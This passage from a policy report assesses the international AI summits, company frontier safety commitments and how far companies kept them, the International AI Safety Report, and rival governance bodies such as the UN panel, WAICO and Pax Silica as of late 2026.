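South Korea and Britain chaired the second summit on 21–22 May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU declared that safety, innovation and inclusivity were connected goals (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). The next day ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which China did not sign. According to Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*, these governments promised to agree on shared thresholds for risks that would be unacceptable without safeguards. This was probably the most specific promise governments made at any of the summits, but the Paris summit's statement the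 following February set no thresholds.

### Paris and New Delhi

France and India hosted the third summit on 10–11 February 2025. Its main text was the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) reports that the signatories prioritized making AI sustainable and the summit also set up an observatory on AI's energy use under the International Energy Agency. China was among the 58 countries that signed on the day. The number of signatories later grew to 64, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*.

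The United States and Britain refused to sign. The American government gave no immediate reason, while British officials complained that the text lacked practical detail and offered too little on global governance. The economist Abdel-Hameed Nawar argues in *Global AI governance at a crossroads* that the United States objected because the statement might lead to international limits on its freedom to regulate. If so, the two governments refused for nearly opposite reasons.

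The United States did sign the declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026, as did China. At first 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed it, and Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a later total of 91 and lists respect for national sovereignty among its themes. That theme fits Nawar's view that the American government accepts voluntary co-ordination but rejects anything resembling global governance. The Paris statement was not binding either, so its wording must have mattered more to the Americans than any duty it imposed.

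| Summit | Signatories | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries on the day | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two organisations at first | Signed | Signed |

The United States and China have therefore signed the same summit text twice, and neither text required them to do anything in particular.

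Companies and governments also announced more than $250 billion of infrastructure investment at New Delhi, by Nawar's count, though some would presumably have invested without a summit. The newsletter article *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) welcomed the meeting as a decisive turn from theoretical hazards to spreading AI's benefits. But the hazards were no longer just theoretical by that spring, when Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recounts.

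There was still a good reason to widen the agenda. Most of the countries that signed at New Delhi have no company building frontier models, and they have more to gain from access to AI than from discussing how other countries should test it. A summit devoted only to extreme risks would have given them little reason to come.

### A new host each time

Each summit has had a different name: the AI Safety Summit, the AI Seoul Summit, the AI Action Summit and the AI Impact Summit. The agenda has changed too. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland’s vision for AI* describes Bletchley as concerned with existential risk, Seoul with innovation and security, Paris with economic and social effects, and New Delhi with development and inclusion.

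Choosing a host is simple. Switzerland offered in January 2026 to hold the next summit, and three weeks later President Guy Parmelin announced at the New Delhi summit that it would. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs. Swiss ministries are preparing the summit under Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of CERN. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028.

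Hosts pass on some knowledge. Britain helped run the Seoul summit and India helped run the Paris one, while Switzerland prepared its bid with India and plans to work with the Emirates. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider promised to build on the results of all four earlier meetings. But nobody has the job of recording what governments promised and whether they did it. A permanent organisation's staff would normally put unfinished business, such as the Seoul thresholds, on the next agenda, but in this series it comes back only if the next host is interested.

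A host's plans can also change. According to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*, Parmelin said in February that Geneva would focus on international law and commonly accepted global rules. In August, his government announced two priorities: prosperity for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. International law could fit under the second, but it is no longer a separate priority.

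The gaps between summits are also getting longer. Seoul followed Bletchley by less than seven months, Paris followed Seoul by less than nine, and New Delhi came a year after Paris. The Geneva summit is scheduled for 21–22 June 2027 (Swiss Federal Office of Communications, *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026), 16 months after New Delhi. If the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about 22-fold between New Delhi and Geneva.

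### What companies promised at Seoul

The most testable result of the series is a set of pledges by companies, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies and research organisations signed them at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains eight commitments. Their main requirements were that each signatory should:

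- assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and explain how it chose them;
- describe how it would keep risks below those thresholds, and what it would do if a model reached them;
- "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds;
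- assign staff and resources to this work, and report publicly on how it was carrying out the pledges.

Signatories had to publish a safety framework covering all this by the Paris summit in February 2025. They could change their approach later if they explained why in public. The text named no one to check compliance and set no penalty.

#### Who complied

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, showed in late 2025 that 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. Six had not: the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI), Inflection AI, Mistral AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts IBM and Samsung as failures, for a total of eight.

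The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, checked more recently, but its index covers only seven of the twenty signatories. It used evidence up to 3 June 2026, nearly 16 months after the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had frameworks by then, but Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, did not.

So all the leading American developers did what they had promised, at least on paper. Some would have done it anyway. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, notes that the Seoul commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted, so the pledge can account for at most nine of the twelve. It probably accounts for several of those. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025, either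 in the six weeks before the deadline or after it.

Watchdog groups criticized the companies that missed the deadline, but the companies faced no formal consequence, and the Future of Life Institute still listed Mistral and Z.ai as signatories in July 2026. Mistral may face more pressure from the EU because it has signed the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework even if it never publishes one.

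#### What the frameworks contain

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. No company reached 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept, although setting risk thresholds was one of the central promises at Seoul.

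This is a hard standard for a young field, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. But they calculate that a company that matched the best of its competitors on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so a large part of the shortfall isn't due to the state of the science.

The promise to stop has fared worse. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute is not a neutral judge, since its index also tracks whether companies endorse a call to prohibit superintelligence. But Stelling and colleagues had already found commitments that seemed to weaken between versions without a clear justification. The Seoul text made no exception for competition, but it allowed companies to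 revise their approach if they gave reasons, so it is arguable whether these changes break it.

Anthropic and OpenAI now favour having the option of a pause, but only if well-funded rivals in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. This is the League's sanctions problem again, since a company that stops alone takes all the losses while its rivals carry on. No company can arrange such a deal by itself. Governments could try, but no summit declaration so far has included terms for one.

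The commitments have had more effect through legislation. California now requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks. It can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Legislators could write such rules more easily because companies had already agreed on what kind of document a framework was.

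### The International AI Safety Report

The summits' most continuous product is a scientific review of what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses and how well people can manage them. The British government commissioned it, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has chaired it from the start. A draft was ready for Seoul, where governments resolved to support further editions. Full reports came out before the Paris and New Delhi summits, with shorter updates in between.

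More than 100 independent experts write the report, with advice from a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Its secretariat is based in the UK AI Security Institute, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The report is therefore the only part of the summit series with a standing office, which may help explain why it has continued through three changes of host and theme.

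The United States backed the first full report but, as Bengio confirmed, declined to back the 2026 edition, which China, Britain and the EU all supported. The 2026 edition was still published, because the experts do not need any government's approval of their findings. But it lost the support of the government with the most influence over frontier developers, in a year when it found that the evidence for several risks had grown substantially.

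The report also does some of the follow-up that the summits lack. The November 2025 update counted the companies with safety frameworks and cited research showing that companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarking and worst on protecting model weights from theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the SaferAI study by Stelling and colleagues, which scored the frameworks. Bengio's team has no power to do more than publicise a broken promise.

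Its main weakness is that it depends on Britain. The United Nations now has a scientific panel on AI, which published its first report in 2026, so a future British government could decide that it doesn't need to pay for a second one. The computing bureau in Rome lost its funders after UNESCO began similar work.

### How strong is the series?

| Feature | The AI summits in December 2026 |
|---|---|
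| Legal basis | Declarations and voluntary pledges, with no binding duties |
| Staff and money | Each host pays for its own summit; Britain houses the report's secretariat |
| Who is in | Around 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China; companies take part and make pledges |
| Decision rule | None that binds anyone; a government that objects does not sign |
| Checking and response | No official checks; METR and other outside groups track company pledges |
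| Cost of leaving | None |
| Continuing useful service | The safety report, and an occasion for other groups to meet |

By these standards, the summit series is weaker than the institutes' network, whose members at least do technical work together between meetings. But several of its weaknesses also have advantages.

Informal summits are quick. Companies made their Seoul pledges less than seven months after the first summit, whereas UNESCO's members needed ten years to set up their computing centre. A single government also can't block the rest. When the United States refused to sign the Paris statement, 58 countries signed it anyway. Under the League's unanimity rule, that refusal could have blocked the statement.

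A government can decline to sign one AI summit's statement and sign a later one without penalty. China stayed out of the Seoul statement but signed in Paris nine months later, and the United States refused in Paris but signed in New Delhi a year later. Neither had to apply for readmission, pay arrears or ask a legislature to ratify anything. A treaty organisation might have lost both for much longer, and few other AI meetings give the two governments a common text to sign.

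Informal groups can also last. The G7, the group of large industrial democracies, has met since the 1970s with a rotating host and no treaty or permanent secretariat. It remains useful enough that its leaders brought the heads of frontier AI companies to their 2026 summit in Évian (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026).

This comparison is too favourable to the AI summits, though. The G7 has only seven members, with similar political systems and broadly shared interests, and their officials work together all year to prepare each meeting. It also leaves some of its follow-up to the OECD, which has its own staff. Under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, companies answer a questionnaire about their safety practices and the OECD publishes the replies. Participation is voluntary here too, and only three of the six companies from G7 countries in the Future of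 Life Institute's index had taken part, but anyone can look up which ones did.

The AI summits could copy that arrangement without a treaty. Governments could ask the OECD, or the office behind the safety report, to publish before each summit a list of what governments and companies promised at earlier summits and what they have done since. Some governments would dislike the list, and the American government might refuse to take part, but under the summits' loose rules it could not stop the others.

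Without something of this kind, the series could become a zombie, meeting regularly without making progress. It isn't one yet, because the safety report continues and company frameworks now have a place in law. But the report, the company commitments and the institutes' network all grew out of the first two summits, and neither Paris nor New Delhi produced anything comparable on extreme risks. Large attendance and a growing list of signatories make this easy to overlook.

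A summit is cheap enough to be worthwhile even if it achieves little. The main event in Geneva should cost roughly a tenth of what Britain spends on its AI Security Institute in a year. A greater danger than wasted money is that governments will cite a signed declaration as evidence that they are dealing with frontier risks, and feel less need to negotiate anything harder.

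## What do the UN's AI bodies and the rival groupings show so far?

Governments set up an international body for AI three years before the first summit, and it already no longer operates as a separate organisation. Since then, the UN has created a scientific panel and a global meeting on AI, and China has brought 37 other countries into a treaty for an organisation in Shanghai. Much of what governments and companies announced in autumn 2026 consists of declarations and proposals.

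### The Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) began as a 2018 Canadian plan for an international AI panel modelled on the UN's climate science panel. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) describes how Canada and France took the plan to the G7, where every member except the United States supported it. The United States joined in 2020, partly to influence the new body and partly to build a coalition that would isolate China. It also got the name changed to avoid association with the climate panel. The partnership opened that year with 15 members and a secretariat at the OECD.

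Centres in Montreal and Paris ran the working groups, so two countries controlled almost all the substantive work. The other members had little sense that the body was theirs. The arrangement also made it hard to raise money, since a government can rarely pay another government's research centre, and the founders had attracted members by suggesting that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. Staff came and went, and the early momentum faded. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years, which is less than the budget of the small American testing centre.

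The members also disagreed about what the partnership was for. Many experts joined expecting to recommend policy. The United States and some large European countries insisted that governments would make policy elsewhere, and wanted the partnership to supply practical tools. Meanwhile, the OECD produced such tools, including a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a project to track AI incidents. Experts who wanted their work to have an effect moved towards the OECD.

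In July 2024 the OECD announced that the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) would merge with the OECD's own AI work. The merged body kept the GPAI name. It gained a share of the OECD's regular dues and can now contribute directly to OECD policy recommendations. It covers 44 countries, six of which had not taken part in the OECD's work before.

The merger counts as integration under Debre and Dijkstra's definitions, but the partnership had also failed in the ordinary sense, because it never became the authoritative scientific panel that Canada proposed. Brookings calls its growth from 15 members to 29 its most demonstrable success, but that is a modest achievement for a research body. The merger itself was sensible, because the OECD took in the partnership's experts and members. UNESCO, by contrast, refused the staff and debts of the computing bureau in Rome when it took over the bureau's work.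 Governments might have saved four years by giving the OECD the job in 2020, although India and Singapore, which helped found the partnership but do not belong to the OECD, might then have been slower to join.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly agreed in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI. On 26 August 2025, it adopted the terms of reference for the panel and for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (*Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы*, 2025).

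The panel has 40 members from all five of the UN's regional groups and a three-year mandate. Its co-chairs are Maria Ressa, a journalist, and Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report. With Bengio at the head of both reviews, they are less likely to contradict each other by accident, but each is also a weaker check on the other.

The panel presented its first report in July 2026. It found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China about 15 per cent, and all other countries about 10 per cent. It also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while methods for reliably controlling the agents lagged behind. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) adds that the panel identified more than 40 types of AI governance instrument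 worldwide, most of them voluntary and run by companies.

The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence, according to Brookings. This avoids the confusion that frustrated GPAI's experts, who offered advice governments had not asked for. But it leaves governments to decide what follows from the evidence, and the UN forum where they can do this may not last as long as the panel.

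### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

All 193 UN members could take part in the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, alongside companies, academics and civil society groups. The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, data and computing power) first, while most other groups put safety first. The United States took part at working level, through a White House science adviser who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

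The main idea from the meeting was a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing AI initiatives without creating a world regulator. Costa Rica suggested that countries aim for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. This would mean shared terms, comparable risk categories and incident reports that countries can compare. Chatham House supports the approach but accepts that it cannot bind the United States or China. The goal is modest but reasonable for the UN, because a common form for reporting AI accidents would be useful even to governments that agree on little else.

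The General Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027. If it does not renew the Dialogue, the panel will keep writing reports, but the meeting they are written for will have ended. The ten months between the two sessions are also a long time in this field. By the panel's range of doubling times, the tasks that AI agents can complete will grow by a factor of 2.7 to 5.7 in that period.

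A new Secretary-General cannot abolish the Dialogue, because the Assembly created it, but Chatham House warns that one could give it low priority. António Guterres, who has promoted it heavily, leaves office on 31 December 2026. He has also proposed a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing, which would give poorer countries the kind of help they asked for in Geneva. The fund is still a proposal, but Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) note in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that more than 20 governments have offered centres for a related training network.

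### The Shanghai organisation

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, ten days after the Dialogue opened, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. They included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Brazil, but no major Western democracy. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai.

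Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists them as Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By 9 November the Chinese government counted 38 founding members.

#### What the agreement requires

In *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, 孙 and 周 (2026) write that the agreement covers the organisation's purposes, structure, decision-making and membership. Neither their account nor the foreign ministry's gives the voting rule, the number of ratifications needed for the agreement to take effect, or the terms for leaving. These rules would show whether other members can outvote the country that founded and hosts the organisation. The official principles of sovereign equality and consultation suggest equal votes or consensus,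 but do not rule out privileges for some members. The League's Covenant gave each member one vote but reserved permanent Council seats for great powers.

孙 and 周 report three areas of work:

- training, joint research and wider access to AI for developing countries;
- matching countries that need AI services with those that can supply them, and encouraging open-source projects;
- supporting the UN's role in AI governance.

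They add that membership will not stop countries from working with others or unnecessarily limit their AI development. So although WAICO has a treaty, its members may have few duties they could break.

#### Does it exist yet?

Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) prematurely announced the organisation's creation the day after the signing. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify and would keep working to get the organisation running (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). The Russian government has since accepted the agreement, and its foreign ministry is to notify China (Казаков, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, 2026).

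Governments signed up to the trade organisation planned in Havana, but it never came into being because most waited for the United States to ratify. WAICO's prospects are better in that respect because its main sponsor ratified first.

#### Rival to the UN or a supplement?

Participants in a Brookings discussion in July said that WAICO was more about appearances than clear commitments, and that few African countries had joined. The claim about African membership was already doubtful, because The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* counts ten African states among the first 29. Sudan, Tanzania and Togo have signed since, so African countries now make up about a third of the members.

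Graylin and colleagues set out two readings of WAICO. In the competitive reading, China wants to set standards and make developing countries dependent on its technology before the UN can agree on anything binding. In the complementary reading, WAICO offers the training and computing power that the UN's proposed fund is also meant to provide, so WAICO and the fund could work together. They think the first reading is right about China's intentions and the second is right about WAICO's work. They therefore recommend that Western governments seek observer status and join technical work on evaluation instead of boycotting the organisation.

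This is good advice as far as training is concerned. Governments in Geneva said that capacity-building was their first priority, and a boycott would not reduce that demand. President Xi has promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, which is only about 1,000 a year, but the UN's fund has not yet offered any. Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi launched in 2023, so the UN's leadership has not treated it as hostile.

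WAICO looks much less promising as a way to limit dangerous AI. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese regulators mainly worry about information security and whether AI output follows state content rules. They thought proposals about losing control of advanced AI were unlikely to get far with these regulators, but proposals to co-operate against criminals and terrorists who use AI might. WAICO has a powerful sponsor and fairly undemanding work, which are among the features that helped earlier bodies last. But its dependence on one government is a risk, as the computing bureau's experience showed when France, Italy and Spain stopped paying.

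### American and European groupings

The United States has concentrated on supply chains. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration on securing semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Ten partners joined in June 2026, including the EU, Germany, Argentina and Kazakhstan, bringing the total to 24. The State Department plans to fund three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each, starting with a pilot to speed up shipments through Panama's ports.

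Several participants in the Brookings discussion questioned what Pax Silica offers its members, because it has no public plan. Many signatories wanted assurance that they would keep access to the most advanced American models. If membership comes to affect that access, leaving Pax Silica could harm a country more than leaving any other AI grouping, even though the declaration is not binding.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has gone furthest in law, with a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Canada, Israel and Japan have signed it, as have European states. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* shows that the EU signed in September 2024 and ratified in May 2026. The treaty deals with people's rights rather than the testing of frontier models.

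### The calls and proposals of autumn 2026

In September, 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international body. They could start testing without one, because a government can require tests of models sold in its own market, as the EU already can. An international body would help mainly by sparing companies a different test in each country and by giving smaller countries access to expertise they lack.

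OpenAI proposed a coalition led by the United States. A group of willing countries could agree on stricter rules than a worldwide conference could, but those rules would not bind China, whose companies build the best open-weight models. OpenAI also has a stake in the outcome because the coalition would set rules for its products. The American government's agreement with company executives, reached the same autumn, is narrower still because it places no duties on other governments.

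On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The text has no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The promise to share alerts is the most useful part, since one company's warning could help others find the same fault, but it would be more useful if all the leading developers took part.

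Two weeks later, in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera (November 2026) reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. The UN's record suggests that a year is too short. The General Assembly took 11 months to move from agreeing on a scientific panel to adopting its terms of reference, and the panel's first report came ten months after that. A framework with independent oversight would require far more of governments than this panel, which only gives advice, and Guterres's successor would have to negotiate it.

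#### What the United States and China might agree on

Before President Trump and President Xi were due to meet on 24 September, Graylin and colleagues wrote that AI governance could come up. Their Chinese contacts were willing to co-operate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. They most often asked for Chinese companies to be removed from American sanctions and export-control lists. Several also supported, without prompting, an international standard for testing AI safety, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency's work. Neither government signed the Paris Call in November, even though its text on outside testing was loose.

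A smaller agreement may be easier to reach. Graylin and colleagues point to the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to stop encounters between their navies from escalating. Neither side had to trust the other or give up any ships. An AI version might start with a shared list of incident types, a common form for reporting them and thresholds for deciding which are urgent. They also suggest that each country recognise some of the other's tests.

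They acknowledge the sceptics' objection that removing companies from the lists would give China real capability in return for goodwill. In response, they propose starting with a few less sensitive companies and making the change conditional. That lowers the risk, but the exchange would still be uneven unless China offered something the United States could check. A shared reporting form avoids this problem because neither side has to give up an advantage first.

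### Which of these bodies exist?

| Body or initiative | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Working, with one report published |
| UN Global Dialogue | Has met once; one more session planned |
| Global Partnership on AI | Continues as part of the OECD |
| WAICO | 38 founding members; China was still setting it up in November |
| Council of Europe convention | A treaty, which the EU has ratified |
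| Pax Silica and the Paris Call | Non-binding declarations |
| International testing body, US-led coalition, UN framework and fund | Proposals |

The next table compares the three approaches on the seven features used for the institutes and the summits.

| Feature | UN | Shanghai | Western groupings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | General Assembly resolutions | A treaty | Mostly pledges, plus the Council of Europe treaty |
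| Staff and money | The UN hosts both bodies; the AI fund is only proposed | China is founder and host | OECD dues for the partnership; American funds for Pax Silica |
| Who is in | All 193 member states | China and Russia, but not the United States | The United States in some; China in none |
| Decision rule | The Assembly sets mandates; the experts write the report | Official summaries do not give it | Governments choose which texts to sign |
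| Checking and response | None | None announced | Outside testing "where appropriate" under the Paris Call |
| Cost of leaving | Very low | Perhaps the loss of training and projects | Perhaps less access to American technology |
| Continuing useful service | Evidence and a meeting place | Training and help with using AI | OECD definitions and incident tracking |

The legal form of these bodies is a poor guide to how much they require of their members. The Shanghai organisation has a treaty but promises not to burden anyone, while the Paris Call is only a declaration but does mention outside tests. The UN has the right members for a worldwide rule but no power to check whether countries follow it. The American government sent an adviser to the UN's meeting rather than a minister.

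### Insurance against failure, or a new split?

Having several bodies helps protect against failure if they would fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three bodies has a 50 per cent chance of failing. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that all three fail is 12.5 per cent. Now suppose instead that there is a 40 per cent chance that rivalry between the United States and China causes all three to fail, and that otherwise each has a one-in-six chance of failing for its own reasons. Each body still has a 50 per cent chance of failing, but the chance that all three fail rises to about 40 per cent.

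Separate bodies therefore protect well against problems within a single body, such as a confused mission or an unreliable budget. When the Global Partnership struggled with both, the OECD was able to take over. Separate bodies protect much less against a conflict between the two leading powers, which is the most likely cause of failure for limits on dangerous AI. A backup must also be able to do the failed body's job. The UN could run training courses if WAICO closed, but a Western coalition could not replace an agreement that binds China.

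Today's AI groupings are less sharply divided than aviation was between the wars, when the United States and its neighbours wrote a separate convention because they were outside the first. Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO, Brazil belongs to WAICO and the Global Partnership, and Georgia has signed both the Shanghai and the Council of Europe treaties. These countries can pass information between the groupings and have reason to oppose rules that would force them to choose one. If Reinsberg's finding on overlap holds here, shared members may also help the bodies survive, whether or not they address frontier risks.

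Competition could help countries that want training or cheaper computing, since the UN, China and the United States would each have to make a better offer. But competition over testing and safety standards would do harm. If WAICO and the Western institutes approved models by incompatible methods, a company could present whichever result suited it, and a government that wanted the cheaper model could cite an official approval to justify choosing it. Chatham House suggests avoiding this through common evaluation methods, which smaller groups of countries could develop first.

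The split would become more serious if the United States made access to its models depend on staying out of WAICO, or if China attached a similar condition to its training and technology. Countries such as Kazakhstan would then have to pick a side. WAICO's first work programme should give an early indication. Training courses would leave room for co-operation with the UN, while its own safety standards, written without the Western institutes, would point towards two separate systems. Graylin and colleagues also suggest watching whether any OECD country asks for observer status.
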